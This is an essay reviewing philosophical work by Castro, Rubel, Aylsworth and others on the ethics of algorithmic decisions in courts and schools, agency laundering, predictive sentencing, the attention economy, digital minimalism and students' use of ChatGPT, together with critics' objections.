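The authors also argue that even if a flawed tool could improve on biased and arbitrary human judges, a court can look for a third option. They cite Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who studied software that selected patients for extra medical care. It used past spending as a stand-in for illness, so Black patients, who had received less care, had to be sicker to qualify. The software was probably better for everyone than having none, but the researchers showed that a version using patients' health conditions worked about equally well for Black and white patients.

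### The right to know

After an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak or walk, his mother Carmen wanted him to move in with her. Her apartment complex screened him with an automated tool, which returned a notice of a disqualifying criminal record. The notice didn't list the offense, date or outcome. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but the manager turned him down.

Rubel and colleagues argue that people in this position have a claim to information, for two reasons. The first is practical. Catherine Taylor lost job and credit opportunities because background-check companies had a false drug charge in her file. Once she knew about the charge, she could at least try to disprove it, whereas Carmen Arroyo did not know what to disprove. The second reason is that people need to understand their own situation, even when they can do nothing about it. This is why a kind lie can be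 disrespectful even if it has no effect on what the deceived person does.

The book says that people have a claim to information about a system if it has limited what they can do in an important part of their lives and the information would help them correct or reduce the damage. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors while supposedly judging people on things they are responsible for. Under similar conditions, people also have a claim to get false data about them corrected. One company in Taylor's case had a policy of never correcting false data.

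Other considerations can outweigh these claims, and the book doesn't specify exactly how much information is enough. Carmen Arroyo needed to see the record, and the software's code would have been little use to her. Loomis is a harder case because his scores depended on how a secret formula weighed his answers.

### Agency laundering

Suppose the chair of a university department wants to abolish a field of study. The chair has the power to do this alone but would rather avoid a fight, so the chair appoints a committee of people who already agree. When colleagues complain, the chair says that the committee decided. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this agency laundering, after money laundering. It has five conditions:

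1. Someone is morally responsible for a certain area of decisions.
2. They make sure that something else, such as a committee or a program, helps to cause what happens there.
3. They suggest that it has a quality such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far they caused the outcome themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to give a proper account of events they are responsible for.

The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. A chair who believes in democratic decisions may also appoint a committee and correctly guess how it will vote. But that chair only has to explain the decision to appoint the committee, and can do so honestly.

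Castro and his coauthors think the Houston school district laundered its agency. The district was responsible for firing teachers, used the model to help decide whom to fire, and defended it as a reliable measure of student progress. A model can measure students' progress well without showing how much of it is due to their teacher. By talking about progress, the district obscured its choice to fire teachers over results they did not control, and it gave them the faulty explanation that they were ineffective.

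The Houston case is less clear than the committee case. The chair knew the real reason and hid it, but Houston's officials may have sincerely believed that the model identified bad teachers. If so, they gave their real reason, and it was a bad one. The authors leave open whether people can launder their agency by accident, and whether Houston's officials did so seems to depend on the answer.

Uber is a better example. Its app told drivers that fares were likely to surge at certain times, such as New Year's Eve. If enough drivers responded, the surge disappeared and they earned the normal rate. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had designed the pricing system and sent the messages. The authors contrast this with reminding a driver that she is close to her goal of earning $50, which may be manipulative but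 doesn't hide what Uber is doing.

They don't think the courts laundered their agency in Loomis's case. The trial judge gave reasons for the sentence that were independent of the risk score, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court required judges to give such reasons whenever they use risk scores. It also barred them from using the scores to set the length of a sentence. They admit that a judge could see a score first and then find reasons to match it, and that no one could tell this from the written opinion.

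### Elections and political legitimacy

In the book, Rubel and colleagues also consider what citizens need to judge their government. Adapting a view of the philosopher Fabienne Peter, they hold that a policy can be legitimate because it is good and people have sound reasons to believe it is, because citizens have democratically agreed to it, or through some combination of the two. In each case, citizens have to form their beliefs or give their agreement autonomously.

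Predictive policing can interfere with the first route. PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen, had some success against burglary. Los Angeles police then used such forecasts as a reason to send helicopters over the marked areas. The success against burglary took the place of evidence about the helicopter flights, which made it harder for residents to judge the policy on its merits.

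Cambridge Analytica and the Internet Research Agency interfered with the second. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used data from a personality app that about 270,000 people had downloaded. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, possibly covering 87 million people in all. The firm used psychological profiles to target political ads. The Internet Research Agency, which the Russian state supported, ran fake American groups such as "Blacktivist" and "Stop All Immigrants" that attracted real members.

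The authors argue that many of those members would feel alienated from their support if they learned that Russian agents had built the groups to exploit and enrage them. If so, their support fails the authenticity condition. The campaigns also spread falsehoods and provoked strong emotions, which make it harder to think for oneself.

The argument works better for joining a group than for voting. A woman who joined "Blacktivist" because she opposed police shootings would presumably leave on learning who ran it, but she would still oppose police shootings. It is also unclear how well the targeting worked. Aleksandr Kogan, the psychologist whose app supplied the data, said the firm tried to sell "magic". The authors claim only that such campaigns hinder citizens in making their government legitimate, and do not say that any election result was illegitimate.

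### Does the argument need autonomy?

In *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, Hill agrees with the verdicts on COMPAS and the Tennessee teachers but thinks the theory of autonomy adds nothing to them. In Hill's view, the verdicts rest entirely on considerations about reliability, responsibility, stakes and burdens, which other moral theories can also use. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, will expect bad results from firing people on unreliable scores. A virtue ethicist will say that a good employer wouldn't do it. Hill instead suggests that using an algorithm is wrong if every plausible moral theory and common sense agree that it is.

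He also offers a counterexample to the original test. In it, an AI looks after the few survivors of a nuclear war but will torture and kill them all if they ever agree on a moral principle. It would still be permissible for one survivor to hug another, although no principle that everyone could reasonably endorse would allow it. A defender of the test could reply that each survivor could endorse such a principle as long as the others did not. The test concerns what each person could endorse, which need not mean that everyone does so at once.

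The objection about other theories is more serious, but those theories may not agree as often as Hill expects. Suppose a crude model gets rid of some good teachers along with many bad ones, and students learn more as a result. A consequentialist might approve, but the good teachers would still have a complaint. And if Loomis would have received the same sentence anyway, it is hard to point to a bad result for him. Autonomy is most useful in cases like his, where a person seems wronged but no worse off. Hill's test also doesn't cover cases in which the theories disagree.

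### Longer sentences for predicted crimes

Castro later used a strategy much like Hill's. In *Does predictive sentencing make sense?*, Castro, Rubel and Schwartz (2024) argue that no plausible theory of punishment justifies giving people longer sentences just because they are likely to reoffend. Their example is Paul Zilly, whom Wisconsin convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had agreed to a year in county jail. The judge saw Zilly's COMPAS forecast, called it "about as bad as it could be" and gave him two years in state prison.

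Consequentialists justify punishment by its good effects, mainly less crime. But longer sentences do little to deter people, partly because many offenders give little thought to the distant future. California's three-strikes law prevented about 31,000 crimes a year at a cost of $4.6 billion, or roughly $148,000 per crime prevented. Spending the same money on police might have prevented a million. Prison stops people from committing crimes outside while they are there, but it can also make them more likely to offend afterward. In a review, David Roodman estimated that more incarceration in the United States has no net effect on crime.

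Retributivists justify punishment by the offense itself. On the most common version, punishment is justified because offenders deserve it. Learning that a speeder will probably speed again doesn't make his first offense more dangerous. Nor does it make him more to blame, since his tendency could come from a brain lesion. Other retributivists say that offenders forfeit some of their own rights by violating other people's, or that punishment cancels an unfair advantage they gained. A forecast changes neither the rights they violated nor the advantage they gained.

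The remaining theories fare no better, according to Castro and colleagues:

- H. L. A. Hart's compromise aims at reducing crime but uses retributive rules to decide whom to punish, so it inherits both sets of problems.
- If punishment expresses the state's disapproval, the state would have to condemn people for a mere tendency, including people who never act on it.
- If punishment is moral education, longer sentences seem to teach the wrong lessons.
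- If offenders consent to punishment by breaking the law, few of them know about predictive sentencing, and it is hard to see why they would reasonably agree to it.

The consequentialist step is the most open to objection. An average effect of zero could hide a benefit from locking up the few people who would otherwise commit many crimes, and risk scores are supposed to identify those people. The argument also needs the same evidence to refute mixed theories, on which desert sets a maximum sentence, say four years, and the court may choose a shorter one to reduce crime.

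The authors have a further argument that doesn't depend on crime statistics. Legal punishment is by definition a response to an offense, so extra prison time for a predicted crime may be crime control, but it isn't punishment. A defender could accept this and say that crime control is a good enough reason to keep someone in prison. The state would then have to justify detaining people for what they might do, without using their conviction to make the extra years look deserved.

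The authors recognize that the argument applies equally to a judge who adds years to a sentence on a hunch. They would keep risk scores, but use them to decide whom to offer treatment. In one study, high-risk offenders who completed a course of cognitive behavioral therapy had a reoffending rate 50 percent lower than those who did not take part, so a forecast like Zilly's could be a reason to offer him therapy.

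## Do we have a duty to guard our attention and do our own writing?

Castro thinks the attention economy wrongs its users, even though they choose to open Instagram and most enjoy at least some of what they find there. By contrast, people have little say in the decision algorithms that courts and school districts impose on them. Castro also makes the less obvious claim that people can wrong themselves by how they use the attention economy's products.

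### A toxic market

In *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, Castro and Pham (2020) treat the attention economy as a market and ask whether we should tolerate it. They use a framework from the political philosopher Debra Satz, who calls a market noxious if it is toxic to important human values. People usually defend markets as using resources efficiently and letting everyone choose freely, and there is a test for each defense. A market fails the harm test if it leaves some individuals extremely badly off or if it damages society, as a market in votes would even if every buyer and seller liked the deal. It fails the agency test if people in the market aren't thinking clearly about their choices or aren't in a position to refuse. Failing badly in one of these four ways can be enough to make a market noxious, and Castro and Pham think the attention economy fails in all four.

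Their main evidence of harm to individuals is the psychologist Jean Twenge's analysis of large surveys, which found that teenagers who spent at least three hours a day on electronic devices were 35 percent more likely to have a risk factor for suicide, such as feeling very sad and hopeless for two weeks. For harm to society, they point to polarization. In one experiment, groups of liberals and groups of conservatives discussed topics such as global warming among themselves, and almost every group came away with more extreme views. The experiment is evidence of what happens when like-minded people get together, but not of how much social media brings them together.

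The evidence on agency comes largely from people who build the products. In his design guide *Hooked*, Nir Eyal recommends a cycle of four steps. A notification gets the user's attention, and she does something easy, such as check her messages. The reward varies, so she may find many likes or only a picture of an acquaintance's cat. Then she adds something of her own, such as a photo, which makes her more likely to come back. Eyal compares the varying reward to a slot machine. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said its creators knew they were "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology." But Eyal was selling a method, so his claim that it works is not the best evidence. A strong habit is also not necessarily an addiction.

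Many people also can't easily refuse to use social media. By 2015, 97 percent of American 12th-graders used it, and some adults need it for work or to find out about a friend's wedding.

Castro and Pham model their proposed regulation on American tobacco policy. One version would require apps and websites to show an unskippable warning that excessive screen time is dangerous to mental health. In a milder version, the industry would set up a board to rate apps for their effect on screen time, much as video game companies have rated their own games since 1994. Castro and Pham would also restrict children's access, but they don't want the state simply to limit everyone's screen time. They think tobacco control worked by changing what the public knew and thought about smoking.

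The tobacco research Castro and Pham quote supports labels less than they suggest. Its list of the most effective measures includes graphic warnings and media campaigns, but also higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free rules. A warning also does little to help someone who has to use WhatsApp for work. They admit that this problem doesn't depend on ignorance, and say their concern would disappear if people also had a way to opt out of the hooks. Their argument seems to support requiring companies to offer an opt-out more directly than it supports labels.

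### From autonomy to digital minimalism

The work with Aylsworth is mostly about the person holding the phone. Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *Kantian Ethics and the Attention Economy*, recall that they began by complaining to each other, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, about how much they were on their phones. Most books on the subject appeal to self-interest and promise that we will be happier and get more done if we cut down. Aylsworth and Castro thought there might be a moral reason as well. Their argument goes roughly like this:

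1. We have a moral duty to respect autonomy, in ourselves as well as in others.
2. Phones and the services on them threaten autonomy.
3. So we owe it to ourselves to be digital minimalists, who use digital technology intentionally, so that it doesn't conflict with their own ends.
4. We also owe it to others to be attention ecologists, who promote digital minimalism in the people around them.

The duty to respect autonomy comes from Kant, who held that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or anyone else, merely as a means. By "humanity" he meant the capacity to set and pursue ends, and Aylsworth and Castro use the word interchangeably with personal autonomy. In *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) give a short version of an argument from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard that everyone must value this capacity. If we ask someone why she denies that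 it matters, she will offer reasons, and in weighing them she uses, and so endorses, the capacity she says is worthless.

But relying on something is different from valuing it for its own sake. I can rely on a calculator even to work out that I would be better off selling it. The two authors take a more persuasive example from James Griffin, in which a kindly despot offers to make all your decisions and would make you much happier. Griffin would turn him down, and most people probably would too. That suggests we care about running our own lives for reasons other than happiness.

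The argument also depends on the idea that we have duties to ourselves, which fell out of favor in the 1950s. If I owe you money, you can release me from the debt. So if I owe something to myself, it seems I can release myself whenever I like, and then the duty doesn't bind me. Paul Schofield answers that the person I wrong is my future self. A 25-year-old smoker, for example, can't waive the duty on behalf of the patient she will be at 60.

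To explain how a phone could threaten autonomy, the book divides autonomy into capacity and authenticity, much as *Algorithms and Autonomy* distinguished competence from authenticity. According to the chapter abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, capacity covers abilities such as forming intentions and evaluating commitments, along with freedom from external constraints and from some cognitive inhibitions. The book's first example is Esther, who buys books and opens them, then blacks out and finds herself on Instagram. She has set herself a goal but can't pursue it. In the second, Monica feels pulled to click whenever her work chat program shows a red circle with the number of new messages. Her desire to click seems to come more from the program's design than from anything she cares about, so it may not be authentic.

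Martin Pazdera admires the book but thinks its idea of a digital minimalist is too vague. In *Kant a éra digitálnych technológií* (2025), he objects that "intentional" use comes without clear criteria for when somebody has violated the duty. Suppose a woman means to look at Instagram for ten minutes and stays for forty. If this happens once, she probably hasn't done anything wrong, because Aylsworth and Castro regard digital minimalism as a virtue, a robust disposition, and one lapse doesn't show that she lacks it. If it happens every night and she keeps meaning to stop, she probably has. The cases in between are hard, but that is also true of other virtues, such as generosity. Vagueness will be a much bigger problem if the state is to enforce the duty.

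### What the experiments measured

The book opens with an experiment by Hunt Allcott and other economists, who paid people to quit Facebook for four weeks. The average user wanted around $180 to do it. Those who quit said they were happier, saw more of their family and friends, and used Facebook much less afterward. Aylsworth and Castro report that the quitters' well-being rose as much as if they had earned about $30,000 more a year.

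That figure makes the effect sound larger than it was. Allcott's team measured an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The equivalent sum of money is large because richer people in the data were only slightly happier than poorer ones. The people who quit were also less politically polarized afterward, but they knew less about the news, so it is not clear that quitting made them more autonomous.

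Later studies have also found small effects. Allcott and a larger team ran two more experiments before the 2020 election and published the results in 2025. They compared people who quit Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who quit for one. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations among Facebook users and 0.04 among Instagram users.

Castro and Pham had relied on an experiment by Morten Tromholt, in which people chosen at random quit Facebook for a week. Those who quit reported better concentration and more satisfaction with life, and were 55 percent less likely to feel stressed. But they knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better. When Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 social media experiments in 2024, he could not distinguish the average effect on mental health from zero.

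Castro and Pham also cite a study by Ethan Kross and colleagues, who texted college students five times a day to ask how they felt. Facebook use predicted a later drop in mood, but a drop in mood did not predict more Facebook use. This is some evidence against the idea that unhappy people use Facebook more, though something else, such as a dull evening alone, could cause both the Facebook use and the drop in mood. Pazdera complains that the book doesn't reflect enough on the limits of the empirical studies it cites, and the $30,000 comparison is a good example.

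If the effects are this small, Castro and Pham have a weaker case that the market meets the harm test. They wrote that the noxiousness of the market was "no longer plausibly in doubt," but an average effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation leaves plenty of room for doubt. They could reply that Satz's test is about extreme harm, and that an average hides the people who suffer most. They also acknowledge that social media may be good for older adults. To support that reply, though, they would need evidence about the people social media harms most, which the averages don't provide.

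These experiments do less to weaken the Kantian argument, because it is about autonomy and they mostly measured how people felt. Someone can be content and still have lost control of her evenings. The best evidence of this in Allcott's study is that people who had taken a break from Facebook chose to use it less afterward, which suggests that some of their earlier use was a habit they didn't much want. In a 2022 Gallup poll, nearly 60 percent of American adults said they used their phones too much, including 81 percent of those under 30. People may say the same about television and snacks, so the poll doesn't prove a loss of autonomy. But Esther knows that she isn't reading her books, and if she has a duty to protect her autonomy, she has a reason to change her habits even if most people are fine.

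### Other people's attention

*On the Duty to Be an Attention Ecologist* (Aylsworth and Castro 2022) extends the duty to other people, and the book applies it to particular roles. Parents and teachers should help children develop their autonomy. Friends shouldn't keep breaking each other's concentration. Employers and app developers must not use people as mere means, so Monica's boss may be more to blame than Monica.

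A duty to turn other people into digital minimalists seems to conflict with Kant's own view. He thought we could have a duty to perfect ourselves and a duty to make others happy, but no duty to perfect others. His reason was that a person perfects herself by setting her own ends according to her own idea of duty, and nobody else can do that for her.

Aylsworth and Castro reject the objection. They point out in the ChatGPT paper that Kant also believed educators must promote their students' autonomy, so he can't have thought that we should leave other people's capacities entirely alone. The two views fit together if we distinguish setting someone's ends from removing what stops her from pursuing them. Monica's boss can't decide for her what is worth her attention, but he can stop expecting an answer within five minutes. This distinction works well for employers and developers, who often create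 the distraction. It is less clear what a friend who merely watches someone scroll should do.

The book then turns to which of these duties the law may enforce. Kant distinguished duties of virtue, which nobody may force us to fulfill, from duties of right, which the state may enforce to protect people's freedom. In *The Duty to Promote Digital Minimalism in Others II*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) argue that some harms of the attention economy threaten freedom, such as damage to a child's capacity to set and pursue ends. This could justify laws about schools, workplaces and the design of apps. They also stress culture and education as remedies. Castro also pointed to culture in L&S Magazine's *An Ethical Dilemma*, where he said that "we've made a cultural choice" to let these devices into all kinds of contexts.

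Pazdera finds the legal part less convincing. Kantians are usually wary of paternalism, and he thinks the authors only touch on whether protecting autonomy can justify major interference in technology markets. Children are the easy case because they don't yet have the capacity the law would protect. An adult who likes endless scrolling can say the state is overriding her autonomy in the name of protecting it. A law requiring companies to let users turn the feature off would avoid this complaint, but a ban would not. The small average effects also matter more here, because a legislature restricts everybody and can't rely on Esther's knowledge of herself.

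Finally, the book extends its argument to groups. Damon, its third example, braces himself whenever he opens Facebook because his friends and relatives are fighting about masks and Trump. Aylsworth and Castro are concerned with groups organized enough to count as agents, such as a political community. These groups need people to trust them to keep their commitments, and they need to deserve that trust. Aylsworth and Castro think the attention economy undermines both, and with them democratic legitimacy.

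Pazdera calls group autonomy philosophically contested and says the authors never ask whether a group can have autonomy apart from that of its members. They may not need group autonomy in that sense. If Damon's neighbors are so suspicious of each other that they can't agree on how to handle a pandemic, each of them has lost the ability to do something that takes cooperation. That is a loss of individual autonomy, whether or not the town has a will of its own.

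### Should students write their own papers?

A chatbot raises a different problem from a news feed because it may help a student do exactly what she intends, which is to hand in a paper by Friday. In the ChatGPT paper, Aylsworth and Castro reject most of the reasons her professor is likely to give for writing it herself, but they still argue that she usually should.

The professor may say that using ChatGPT is cheating, but that is true only while the rules forbid it, and some instructors already allow it. She may say that students will lose an ability, but people lose abilities all the time without much regret. Few of us miss knowing how to change a typewriter ribbon, and Uber drivers manage with a phone instead of memorizing 25,000 streets as London cab drivers do. Employers may want graduates who can write unaided, but they may stop caring about that, as they did about typewriters.

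Aylsworth and Castro have more sympathy for the slogan that writing is thinking, but they don't think it goes far enough. A student can still ask why she should think about difficult material, since counting the blades of grass in the yard is also difficult. A good answer has to identify something valuable for its own sake, show that it really is valuable, and explain why writing papers promotes it well enough that skipping them would be a failure.

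Their own answer is that we have a duty to cultivate our autonomy, and that we ought to take a good and unique opportunity to do so unless we have a good reason not to. Writing a humanities paper is one of these opportunities. Suppose a class reads Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*. A student who writes her own response has to decide what she thinks about eating meat, and an expert tells her where her reasoning goes wrong. She practices working out which ends are worth having, at an age when she is choosing a career and a way of life. If she has a chatbot write the response, she may pass the course without considering the question herself.

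The duty leaves some latitude, so not every missed opportunity is wrong. They explain the limits of that latitude with David Velleman's example of a man committed to swimming twice a week. One morning the pool is open and he has nothing better to do, but he doesn't feel like going. If that is enough to keep him home, he was never really committed to swimming. Similarly, a student who skips the paper because it is unpleasant shows that she isn't committed to her own autonomy.

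The example also shows a weakness in the argument. The swimmer can miss one morning for a good reason and go back on Thursday. Similarly, a philosophy major may write 30 papers, and it is hard to see how the 27th could be a unique opportunity. The argument seems to work best for a student who takes only one humanities course and may never get this kind of feedback again.

The duty covers papers in which students give or evaluate reasons for a substantial conclusion, such as that we have free will. The assignment has to be well designed, and someone has to read the paper carefully and comment on it. So instructors have duties too, as do the administrators and legislators who decide how many students each instructor teaches. High school students can have the same duty under the right conditions. Aylsworth and Castro see nothing wrong with letting a chatbot write up a conference trip for reimbursement.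 They also accept that oral exams or discussions could serve the same purpose as a paper. If so, a graded argument between a student and a chatbot might qualify, as long as the student thought through her own side of it.

Aylsworth and Castro are stricter about small uses, such as fixing an awkward sentence or finding an objection. One objection to this strictness is that chess players have become stronger by studying with computers. They reply that Magnus Carlsen mastered chess first, and would not have done so if a machine had made his moves for him as a boy. But players who study with computers mostly use them to check their own moves, which is closer to asking for an objection than to having the computer write the paper. The better argument for strictness is that students under pressure give in to temptation and persuade themselves that they have had only a little help. Aylsworth and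 Castro therefore favor a complete ban for some assignments.

The paper has at least two critics, Gorrieri and Sticker. Aylsworth and Castro (2025) replied to Gorrieri in *ChatGPT and Writing Assignments*. In *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, Sticker (2026) is sympathetic to using Kant here but thinks the argument relies on an ambiguous idea of humanity and has the absurd implication that every student should specialize in the humanities. He would rather apply Kant's ban on treating other people as mere means, because AI may threaten the standing of some workers. Aylsworth and Castro (2026) defend the argument against all three objections in *Using AI, Using Humanity*.

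The charge of ambiguity has some basis in the original paper. If humanity is the capacity to set and pursue ends of any kind, a chatbot that gives a nursing student six more hours to study for an exam may support her humanity. The case for writing papers depends on a narrower capacity, the ability to judge which ends are worth pursuing. The authors say this ability is central to autonomy, but they then need to explain why it should take priority over the nursing exam.

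The objection about specializing is easier to answer. A duty with latitude requires people to cultivate their judgment sometimes and to some extent. Wanting to be an engineer is a good reason not to major in philosophy, but it doesn't justify letting a chatbot write the one philosophy paper an engineering student has to hand in. Sticker could be right about the workers without the two authors being wrong about the student. Even if her professor allowed chatbots and nobody lost a job, so that she used no one as a mere means, there would still be a question about what she owes herself.
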